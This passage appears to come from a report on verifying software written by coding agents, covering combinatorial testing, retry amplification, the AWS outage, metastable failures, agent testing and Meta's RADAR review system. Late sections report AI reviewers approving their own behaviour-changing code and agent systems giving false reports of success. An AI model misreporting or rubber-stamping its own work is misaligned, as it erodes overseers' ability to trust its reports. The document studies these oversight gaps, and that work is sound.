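Any two columns contain all nine combinations, from normal and normal to down and down. A table with this property is called a covering array. No table with fewer rows could do this, since two services alone have nine combinations. *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) defines a covering array as having strength t if, for any t columns, every combination of values appears in at least one row. The table above has strength two.

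For the example's 30 services, the smallest array of strength two has between 14 and 22 tests. The lower limit is 14 because *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives that as the exact minimum for ten factors with three values each, and thirty such factors need at least as many tests as ten factors do.

The upper limit comes from a method that Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, describes for joining two small arrays. A planner can apply it in two stages:

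1. Divide the services into nine groups of up to four, and number the places in each group from one to four. Run the nine tests above on all the groups at once, so that services in the same place always share a condition. This covers every pair of services in different places.
2. Treat each group as a single unit whose members are all normal, all slow or all down. An array for nine units has 13 tests, and these cover every pair of services in different groups.

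The first stage covers any two services in the same group, because they are always in different places, and the second stage covers any two in the same place, because they are always in different groups. The 22 tests therefore cover every pair among up to 36 services.

For 60 services, the same method needs 25 tests, starting from a 12-test array for seven factors instead of the nine-test one. The number of possible pairs has quadrupled, but the team runs only three more tests. Colbourn shows that the minimum number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, so each doubling of the factors adds a roughly constant number of tests.

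Covering larger groups of services takes many more tests. Forbes and colleagues give an approximate upper limit of t × vᵗ × log(vk) tests to cover every group of t factors, given k factors with v values each. For 30 services with three conditions each, that is about 1,500 tests for groups of four and about 20,000 for groups of six. The limit is higher than necessary, since the formula gives 81 tests for pairs and 22 are enough. Even 20,000 one-minute tests would take 100 computers less than three and a half hours.

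Generating the larger arrays can be slow. *Accelerating covering array generation by combinatorial join for industry scale software testing* limited its experiments to 60 factors for groups of four and 40 for groups of five because a widely used generator took so long. Colbourn's tables of the smallest known array sizes went offline in 2025, but *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) points to saved copies and describes software that constructs many of the arrays.

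### Why this helps machines more than readers

A computer can exercise all 435 pairs of services in a single run. It puts each service in its assigned condition, places an order and checks the result, without considering any pair separately.

People reading code can't combine the work in this way. To predict the outcome of one test, a reader would have to think through each connection in turn to work out how all 30 services behave under that test's conditions. A person would still need 870 hours to examine the pairs, even if 22 tests cover them. Having fewer pairs would reduce that time, which is one reason to group services behind shared interfaces.

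The computer also needs a correct result to compare against. *Our Research Program* notes that each test normally needs this expected output, which testers call an oracle. Someone who understands the business has to decide, for example, whether the shop should accept an order and charge the customer later, or refuse it, when payments is slow and fraud checks are down. At half an hour per test, deciding the expected results takes 11 hours for 22 tests. For 20,000 tests it takes 10,000 hours, about 18 times as long as the whole audit.

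The team can avoid most of that work by writing rules that apply to every test, such as "no customer pays twice for the same order", and having the computer check each result against them. The computer can detect a crash without any rule, and NIST says that combinatorial methods can find a significant number of faults without a conventional oracle. But the computer will miss other wrong results if nobody thought to write a rule against them. After the tax change, for example, at least one of the 22 tests will have pricing and invoicing in their normal condition and produce the wrong invoice. The test will still pass if no rule requires an invoice to include tax only once.

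The tests also cover only the factors that the team lists. An array whose columns record only whether services are normal, slow or down will miss a fault that depends on the customer's currency. Realizing that currency matters is harder than adding a column for it. At least for pairs, extra columns add few tests, since 25 tests are enough for up to 63 factors with three values.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's argument applies only if the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, and an order system often does. A cancellation that arrives just before a payment may need different treatment from one that arrives just after. Ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million different sequences, and an array of service conditions doesn't test them systematically. Huye and colleagues warn that, at Meta, tools that group requests by the sequence of services they visit can't assume the number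 of sequences will stay manageable.

So far the example's services are ordinary programs written by agents. Testing becomes harder if a service is itself an agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Testers assume, for instance, that they can specify the system's inputs and that its connections to other systems are fixed. A customer service agent at the shop might choose a new tool while running and so create a dependency that no column represents. If the agent also remembered earlier conversations, it might fail a test next week that it passed today.

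## Why services that pass inspection can fail together

Inspection is hard partly because there are so many combinations to check, a problem that more tests and faster computers might solve. It is also hard for a logical reason. A property can hold for every service in a system and still fail for the whole system, so even a perfect inspection of each service can miss serious faults.

### One order, 27 payment requests

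In the example system, the shop's web page calls checkout, checkout calls orders, and orders calls payments. Networks sometimes lose messages, so suppose the web page, checkout, and orders each retry a failed request, making up to three attempts including the first.

A reviewer of any one of these services would have good reason to approve the rule. If payments fails at random on 10% of requests, letting orders try up to three times reduces the failure rate to 0.1%, and payments handles only about 11% more requests.

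Now suppose payments is overloaded and every request to it fails. Orders makes three attempts and returns an error to checkout. Checkout counts that as one failed attempt and calls orders twice more, so payments receives nine requests. The web page then repeats the sequence twice, so one customer's order sends 27 requests to a service that is already overloaded. If all seven callers on the example's longest chain made three attempts each, one click could send 3⁷ = 2,187 requests to the settings store.

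When every layer of services retries failed calls, the retries multiply. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers that each try three times, which multiplies the load on the database by 243. In Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, three layers that each make four attempts turn one user action into 64 database requests. For most operations that use few resources, AWS retries at only one point in the chain. Google suggests considering a limit, such as 60 retries a minute for each running program, after which the program stops retrying failed requests.

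A reviewer can't check the one-point rule by reading one service. The three attempts in orders are correct if the web page and checkout never retry, and dangerous if they do. Someone checking the dependency between orders and payments would also see only three attempts, because the retries that multiply them happen further up the chain.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a far larger failure of this kind on October 19 and 20, 2025. The outage disrupted services in one AWS region for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* doesn't mention AI, so the outage is evidence about interacting programs in general.

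The failure began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. The addresses change often, so AWS had automated the updates. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently so updates could continue if one copy failed. Each Enactor took the latest plan and applied it to the address records one at a time.

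The Enactors had two sensible precautions. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deleted plans that were much older than its own. The precautions failed in this sequence:

1. One Enactor checked its plan and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every record.
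3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
4. The second Enactor began its clean-up and deleted the old plan. This removed every address from the main record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

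AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The check was correct when the Enactor made it, and deleting old plans is harmless if nobody is using them. Since all the Enactors did the same job, a reviewer would have had to imagine two copies at different points in their work to see the problem. Experienced programmers know the risk of checking a condition and acting on it later, so review might have caught this fault. But testing combinations of normal, slow and failed services would not reliably have exposed it, because the outcome depended on the order of events.

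Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other services kept failing. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses a management program that must regularly renew a lease on every physical server. The renewals relied on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. The program then queued more attempts, which made the overload worse.

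AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the management program. The restarts cleared its queues, but renewing the leases took another hour and a quarter. By then, a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual machines started without working connections. Automatic health checks meant to remove broken machines from service sometimes failed on healthy ones. The checking system removed those machines and put them back when the next check succeeded, and this extra work overloaded it.

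AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once and to test the lease recovery at scale. Those two measures address how one service's response to trouble affected others, which fixing the Enactor alone would not have changed.

### Failures that outlast their cause

EC2's lease renewals kept failing after DynamoDB had recovered. This fits a pattern that *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named metastable failure. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues note that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

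A small overload can grow when clients retry rejected requests. In an example from Google, a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. A second later, clients retry those 100 while sending another 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300, and so on. Even if demand falls to 9,000 requests a second, the service may stay overloaded, because it can use much of its capacity on requests that will fail anyway.

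*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a simulation. The server could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Clients repeated any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a mild surge, but after a more severe one its backlog kept growing even when demand had returned to 30, partly because it was processing repeats of requests it had already answered. Either increasing the wait between repeats or serving original requests first prevented the failure.

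The researchers call such faults "sins of composition". Each part would recover from a disturbance if left alone, but its attempts to recover disturb the others. The result can be overload, but at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept rising and falling instead.

Metastable failures are well documented, but nobody knows how common they are. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) draws on a search of hundreds of public incident reports to study 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. These included at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries kept more than half of the 22 failures going. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Because companies publish mainly their worst incidents, often with little detail, the sample can't show what share of all failures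 are metastable.

Engineers' errors, such as faulty releases and settings, helped trigger about 45% of the incidents. A team that merges many more changes is therefore likely to trigger more incidents, unless its error rate per change falls in proportion.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues argue that the root cause is not a specific bug, and one of their examples shows why an inspector might have nothing to correct. A database can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. Both parts work as designed, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. The operator may knowingly accept this risk because avoiding it would require a much larger database.

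Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead trace every metastable failure to a structural fault in how the parts interact, which inspectors can look for before an outage. They designed a replacement for the gaming platform's server manager and proved that it would recover from a defined class of disturbances, without having to know the original fault in advance. Other researchers are developing tools to find these risks before an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is at risk. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) looks for self-sustaining failures by linking observations of how individual faults spread.

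The idea is older than the name. On his blog, the engineer Marc Brooker praised the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew these problems well (Brooker, 2021). Software teams may therefore find useful methods in other fields.

### Correct systems that disagree

Two systems can each follow their own specification and still disagree about what a message means, which can cause a failure without overload or unlucky timing. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) call these cross-system interaction failures in *Fail through the Cracks*. They examined 55 incident reports from Google, Azure and AWS, and attributed 11 (20%) to such failures. Half of the 11 incidents lasted longer than about 106 minutes, and eight also damaged other services.

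In one case, Google removed a monitor that measured how much capacity its user identification system was using. The monitor then reported zero usage. Another system, which set capacity limits, took zero to be the expected load and reduced the identification system's capacity, causing an outage that affected Gmail and YouTube. Reporting zero for a removed monitor and reducing the capacity of an unused system are each defensible.

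Company reports rarely include the code, so the researchers also studied seven open-source systems that companies often run together. In a random sample of 360 serious, resolved problems whose descriptions named at least two of the systems, they found 120 failures of this type. In one, the file system HDFS reported the size of compressed data as −1, and Spark, which processes data, rejected the negative file size and stopped the job. In another, Flink requested computing capacity from a resource manager, YARN, every half-second until it arrived. When YARN took longer than that to respond, Flink added its outstanding requests to each new one, and the total grew into the thousands.

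About half of the 120 failures concerned data that one system passed to another, like the tax and refund faults in the example. Another third involved settings or monitoring. In 42% of cases, developers added a check or better error handling. Common fixes left the error-prone interaction in place.

The 20% figure leaves out some faults between services. Tang and colleagues excluded cases where one system stopped working and another couldn't handle the outage. Their definition would probably also exclude the faulty address updates at AWS, which happened within a single system. They also had to judge many incidents from brief descriptions.

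Their study does support running real services together in tests. When the researchers tested Spark with Hive, a widely used system for storing and querying tables, they found 15 new disagreements, nine of which developers had acknowledged by publication. Tests with stand-ins could miss such faults, as with the refund in pounds. Xu and Sun (2024) add in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that as companies divide software into smaller services, each service becomes simpler but the interactions become more complex and varied. Dividing the example's services further would make each one quicker to read, but could move more of the risk into the connections between them.

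### Secrets that leak only when systems connect

Computer security researchers showed in the 1980s that this problem can arise even when every component provably meets its specification. They were studying noninterference, the requirement that confidential activity have no effect on what an outsider can see. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that some requirements of this kind no longer hold when secure systems are connected.

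Suppose, for example, that the fraud and accounts services both receive confidential reports about customers. Each also sends a random number of dummy messages to a separate archive and publishes whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. The published result reveals nothing about the reports, because the dummy messages make odd and even equally likely.

Now suppose the two services send their dummy messages to each other instead. Each dummy message adds one to both totals, so it can't change whether one is odd and the other even. An outsider who compares the published results can therefore tell whether the combined number of confidential reports is odd or even. If at most one report arrives in an hour, the outsider learns whether one did. Neither service has changed its rules, and each published result still reveals nothing by itself.

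The leak requires messages in both directions. If only fraud sent its dummy messages to accounts, the dummies that accounts sent to the archive would still hide the number of reports. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's more general conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. The example system has feedback even though it has no circular dependencies, because every reply carries information back to the caller.

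*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (McLean, 1994) explains that these security properties are unusual because they can't be checked by examining a single run of the system. An auditor can tell from one run whether any customer paid twice in it. To establish that an outsider can't detect a confidential report, the auditor has to know what else could have happened, since the outsider must see the same thing with or without the report. Removing possible behaviour can therefore break secrecy. An agent that tidied the fraud service by deleting its apparently pointless dummy messages would expose the reports, even though the original service could have taken every remaining action.

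Some security properties do hold however systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one, called restrictiveness, which any combination of systems satisfies if each system does. But a property strong enough to hold under every possible connection may restrict each service more than its actual connections require.

### Why not check the whole system at once

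A team could check the whole system directly instead of reasoning from the parts to the whole. A program called a model checker can explore every state a design can reach and look for one that breaks a rule, such as a state with an empty address record. But each added part multiplies the number of joint states, a difficulty researchers call the state-explosion problem.

Timing makes the problem worse. If each of AWS's three Enactors had only ten steps, the 30 steps could happen in about 5.6 trillion different orders. Model checkers can skip many orders that lead to the same result, and they work well on small, critical designs. A model of the three Enactors might well be small enough to check, but a detailed model of all 30 services in the example probably would not be.

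### When local checks are enough

Reviewers can use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about the whole system from local checks. For each service, they write down an assumption about how its neighbours behave and a guarantee that the service keeps as long as the assumption is true. They then check that each service keeps its guarantee under its assumption, and that its neighbours' guarantees make the assumption true. If all the checks succeed, and no assumption depends on itself through a circle of others, every guarantee holds in the combined system.

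The retry fault is easy to find this way. Payments assumes it will receive at most three requests per customer order. Orders guarantees at most three requests per call from checkout. A reviewer who compares the two statements will notice that they count different things, because checkout may call several times about the same order. If the web page and checkout each guarantee to make only one call per order, payments will receive at most three requests per order, as it assumes, however badly it fails.

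At AWS, the method would also have led engineers to ask whether a newer plan could reach a record between an Enactor's initial check and its update. The Enactor could apply its plan safely only if that didn't happen, and nothing in the other Enactors' behaviour guaranteed that it wouldn't.

Reviewers only have to consider the same services and dependencies as in the 550-hour audit, not the joint states. But they also have to write down the assumptions, and the method can't help with one that nobody thought of. The person who removed Google's monitor would have needed to realize that another system might treat zero as a forecast.

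Guarantees that depend on each other need special care. Suppose the payments service must reply within two seconds if the orders service sends no more than 500 requests a minute, and orders must send no more than 500 a minute if payments replies within two seconds. During a flood of retries, orders sends too many requests because payments is slow, and those requests keep payments slow. Neither service has violated its specification, because each guarantee applies only while the other service stays within its limit.

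A stricter rule solves part of this problem. If each service must keep its limit until after the other has broken its own, neither can be the first to fail, so a system that starts within both limits stays within them. But a power cut could still slow payments down, and the rule would not then require either service to recover. So the team also needs evidence that the system returns to normal after a disturbance, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues provided for the server manager.

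Assume-guarantee reasoning suits rules that reviewers can test on a single run. McLean describes a well-known version by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport and shows that it doesn't apply directly to secrecy properties such as noninterference. *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* (Shi, McDermid and Moffett, 1993) uses similar assumptions and guarantees to develop a form of noninterference that still holds when systems are combined. This form takes account of which systems connect, so it can avoid some of the excessive restrictions needed for a property to hold under any connection.

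### When the services are agents

When coding agents write ordinary services, those services can still communicate through fixed interfaces, so reviewers can compare their assumptions and guarantees before the system runs. This is much harder when the services are themselves agents. As Richard and colleagues explain, the interface between two agents is whatever one produces at run time and the other interprets. Testing the second agent shows how it responds to the tester's inputs, which may differ from what the first agent will send.

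In one military planning example, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans surveillance. Each plan may be sound, but the plans may assume that forces are in different places or that events follow different timetables. The fault doesn't exist until someone combines the plans. Errors can also become more convincing as agents pass them on, and shared memory can change several agents' behaviour at once. Reviewers therefore can't assume that the agents will fail independently.

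Testing the assembled system only partly solves the problem. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A team could test a design like these and still not know whether the coordination had helped.

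Reviewers can still use guarantees if they attach probabilities to them. Suppose each of eight agents in a chain keeps its guarantee in at least 99% of runs. The chance that at least one fails in a run is then no more than 8%, even if their failures are related. With 75 such guarantees, this limit rises to 75%, which is too weak to be useful. The 99% must also hold for the inputs each agent receives from the others, and testing each agent separately can't establish that.

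Another approach is to check the interactions as they happen. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes recording every message and action and testing the record against rules, such as one requiring an agent to verify a decision before acting on it. The checker would also raise an alarm if the amount of unfinished work did not fall for a set number of steps, which may mean that agents are stuck in a loop. The paper reports no results, so the design's effectiveness is unknown.

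*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest practical evidence. It describes two industrial agent systems. In a payroll system, an agent could obtain a valid record number and then use a different one in the next step. In a mapping system, the server could return a success code with an error message instead of a map. The researchers built simplified versions of these systems, and of a third design in which agents share files, then planted faults in them. With both checks on the information passed between steps and controls on the order and repetition of steps, each system gave a correct result or safely refused in 11 of 12 types of test, up from one or two before these were added.

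These tests used constructed faults and no live AI models, so the scores don't predict performance in real use. All the improved systems also failed when the evidence they relied on was wrong. In the mapping system, automatic recovery without a check of the finished map produced more false reports of success. Adding a recovery mechanism can therefore make a system look more reliable than it is.

There is even less evidence about interaction faults in ordinary software written by coding agents. The large studies of metastable and cross-system failures predate widespread use of these agents. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages, but it's unclear from that account whether the faults lay within services or between them. Agents could make interaction faults more common by adding retries to one service without looking at its callers, or less common by comparing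 the assumptions of all 30 services far more often than a person could.

A team can collect its own evidence by recording after each incident whether any service broke its specification. If none did, the team should record which assumption failed and check whether other services rely on it.

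## Choosing which changes people read

The example's six reviewers have 24 hours of reading time a day, and the agents' 60 daily changes need 40. At about 80% utilization, the reviewers can read 29 of those changes, and the other 31 have to merge without a human reader. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. A team can sort changes by estimated risk, have an AI system review some of them, or read a random sample.

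### How Meta sorts changes by risk

Meta's RADAR system combines risk scores with AI review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth that prompted it. In one year, lines of code per change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer by 51%, so the amount of code per developer roughly tripled. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

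RADAR decides in five steps whether a change can merge without a human reviewer. A change that fails any step goes to a person.

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. The author may be a person, an agent following stored instructions (a "runbook"), an AI tool making bulk edits, or a conventional program that applies the same edit in many places.
2. It checks whether the author and the code are eligible. A runbook needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Human authors need a suitable role and a place on an on-call rota. Open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law always go to people.
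3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and RADAR compares the score with a limit.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code and classifies each edit. Removing unused code or adding tests counts as safe, while a security flaw or a large structural change counts as risky. To approve, the AI reviewer must find nothing risky and rate its own confidence at eight or more out of ten.
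5. Automatic validation must succeed, including the company's usual builds and tests.

Changes from the conventional programs skip the risk score and the AI reviewer, because people have already approved the program that makes them. An agent's approved change merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. Human authors can merge an approved change immediately and have a colleague read it later, or skip human review if the change meets stricter criteria.

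The default limit on the risk score is stricter for people than for agents. A person's change must be among the safest 5%, while most AI tools' changes need only be among the safest 20%, and those from the most trusted runbooks among the safest 50%. One likely reason is that a runbook makes the same kind of edit hundreds of times, so Meta can judge it by its record. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which restricts the damage if a trusted one goes wrong.

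### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 a day. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes. The reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

Because RADAR approves only changes that look unlikely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to people, the comparison doesn't show that automated review is fifty times safer than human review. The changes RADAR approves could cause less trouble even if human reviewers were equally skilled.

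Selection alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (60/10 divided by 40/90), even if both received the same review. RADAR also applies its eligibility rules and rejects anything the AI reviewer rates as risky, so selection could plausibly explain the whole difference.

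The incident rate is also calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those may never have been merged at all, in which case they could not have caused an incident. If every incident came from a change that RADAR merged, the rate for those merged changes would still be only about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

A fair test would send a random half of the changes that pass every step to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, but add that experts examined all the incidents and that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means that human review would not have prevented them. This finding supports RADAR, although Meta was assessing its own system with hindsight.

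The results show that Meta can identify hundreds of thousands of changes that seldom cause harm when they merge without a human reader. The safety benefit depends on whether people then read the riskier changes more closely, which the paper does not measure. It also does not give separate incident rates for before and after Meta relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, so the effect of relaxing it further is hard to predict.

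The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change "by over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. If the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, RADAR's time was about 77% shorter. If it means that they took 3.3 times as long, RADAR's time was about 70% shorter. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, which makes sense as written.

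### Sorting changes without Meta's data

Few companies have enough recorded incidents to train a risk model like Meta's. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts review effort using only what is visible when an agent submits a change, such as its size, the types of file it edits and whether its description includes a plan. The study used 33,707 changes submitted by agents on GitHub. Reading the 20% that its model ranked highest would catch 69% of those needing the most review effort.

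When tested on later changes, the model ranked a high-effort change above a lower-effort one about 96% of the time, while ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time. In repositories the model had not seen before, its accuracy fell to 83%, and that of size alone fell to 65%. A team should therefore test such a model on its own changes before relying on it.

The more serious problem is that the model predicts review effort rather than defects. Dao and colleagues measured effort by counting reviews and comments, so a dangerous change that everyone approved without comment would count as low effort, and the twelve-line tax change would probably rank near the bottom.

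Teams can also sort changes by the harm they could do. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should read every change to payments, permissions, database structures or shared interfaces, regardless of who wrote it. This rule needs no incident data, and it should send the tax change to a person. But a program that applies the rule by checking which files changed could miss the tax change. The pricing service still returns a number in the same format, so the file that defines its interface would not change.

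The team also has to decide how thoroughly to read the changes it selects. With a score as good as the one in Meta's illustration, the six riskiest changes each day would include 60% of those that cause incidents. The six reviewers could spend four hours on each, almost enough for the five-hour check of neighbouring services that a 40-minute reading leaves out. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would then merge without human review.

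### When AI reviews AI's code

AI review of AI-written code is already common. In the LeadDev survey, which a seller of AI review sponsored, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. However, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it was merged. A person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged, according to 74% of respondents, but this check catches only false alarms and not the faults the tool missed.

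The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and reviewer from the same model family are likely to miss the same faults because they have similar designs and training. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself, so it can't tell whether the code does what the business wanted.

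Models vary widely in how well they catch their own errors. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernized old code and then judged whether it still behaved as before. They approved 83 of the 262 results in which they had changed the behaviour, or 32%. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. A model's error rate did not predict how well it noticed its errors, so a team can't assume that its best coding agent is also its best reviewer.

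Models did somewhat better when asked to look for a particular kind of fault. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that contained mathematically proven security flaws, and identified 70 as vulnerable. That they could recognize most of the flaws they had written suggests that a separate security review is worthwhile even with the same model. But all 89 pieces were vulnerable, so the test does not show how often the models would wrongly flag sound code.

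A review also adds little if the writer has already done the same checks. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex benefited from reviewing its own drafts, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude had already caught most of the problems a reviewer could find.

Using a different model as the reviewer may catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a stronger model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the stronger model did almost as well, so the gain may have come from the stronger model's ability rather than from the difference between the models.

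The two models' misses were not independent either. If they had been, the models would have found about 64% of the errors between them, given what each found separately. Song matched findings to errors automatically and used models from early 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools. The overlap matters more because it means a team can't multiply two AI reviewers' miss rates to estimate how many errors both will miss.

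Even a useful AI reviewer may not shorten the queue for people. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. They said AI review made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. A growing number of changes may have used up the time the tools saved, or the busiest developers may have been the most likely to adopt them.

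### How good the human reviewers must be

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person is more likely to get it right. Let c be the share of cases accepted without human review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of human-reviewed cases that end up correct. The overall share of correct results is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

If the agent's accuracy, a, stays the same however many cases people review, the share they must review to reach a target accuracy R is (R − a)/(h − a), where h is the reviewers' accuracy. For example, if the agent gets 70% of cases right and the target is 76%, reviewers who get 90% right must review 30% of cases, and reviewers who get 80% right must review 60%. If reviewers are no more accurate than the agent, no amount of human review reaches the target.

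*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with real agents. The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and cases below a chosen level would have gone to a human reviewer. No people reviewed those cases in the study. The researchers assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, then repeated the calculation with other values.

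Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to human review from 53.0% to 76.3%. At 80%, no arrangement that let the agent decide any cases alone qualified for a reliability target above 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, every case went to a person.

The amount of human review needed also depended on how well a system flagged its own doubtful answers. A system with 72.8% accuracy needed human review of 39.2% of cases to meet the target, while one with 72.5% accuracy needed review of only 29.6% to meet the same target. RADAR's AI reviewer also uses a confidence rating, so a team copying that design should check whether low ratings correlate with bad changes.

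The calculation applies to code review, but these percentages come from clinical audits and don't carry over. Most teams don't know their own value of h, though they could estimate it by planting known defects. Overload could lower h, because hurried reviewers miss more. A team that responds to incidents by sending more changes to the same six people may therefore get less benefit than the formula predicts.

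### How many changes to sample

Sorting by risk leaves most of the supposedly safe changes unread, so a team needs to check whether they are safe, for example by reading a random sample.

Suppose a share f of the changes would fail a careful check. The chance that one randomly chosen change passes is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

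P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Moving the power to one side gives (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − P. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of checks needed:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For a failure rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detection, n is ln(0.10)/ln(0.95), or 44.9, so the team needs 45 checks.

| Share that would fail | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
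| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

In the example, reading 45 changes takes 30 hours, a little more than one day of the team's reading time. If only one change in a thousand is faulty, the team would have to read 2,302 changes to have the same chance of finding a faulty one, which would take about 64 days of its reading time.

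The formula assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they notice only 40% of faults, roughly the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a 5% failure rate looks like 2%, and the team needs 114 checks instead of 45. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that reviewers choose changes at random. If they pick changes that look interesting, they may find more faults, but they can't use the result to estimate how many faults remain in the rest.

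Each day, the example's team could spend 80 minutes reading two of its 31 unread changes, chosen at random. It would have read 45 changes in just under five working weeks. If none of them failed, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of such changes were faulty, but a rate of 1% or 2% would remain quite possible.

### Examining people instead of code

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would sample contributions to detect a widespread loss of understanding as agents take over research at the companies developing the most advanced AI. Auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a drop in human review.

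The auditors examine the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if agents wrote all of it. Their organization proposes who should attend, but the auditors can require others who played a material part. Everyone gets too little notice to learn the work from scratch. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask about the design, how the software behaves and fails, the process behind it, the main findings and the analysis of results. At least one person must be able to answer adequately about each important aspect. Nobody has to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field already understands.

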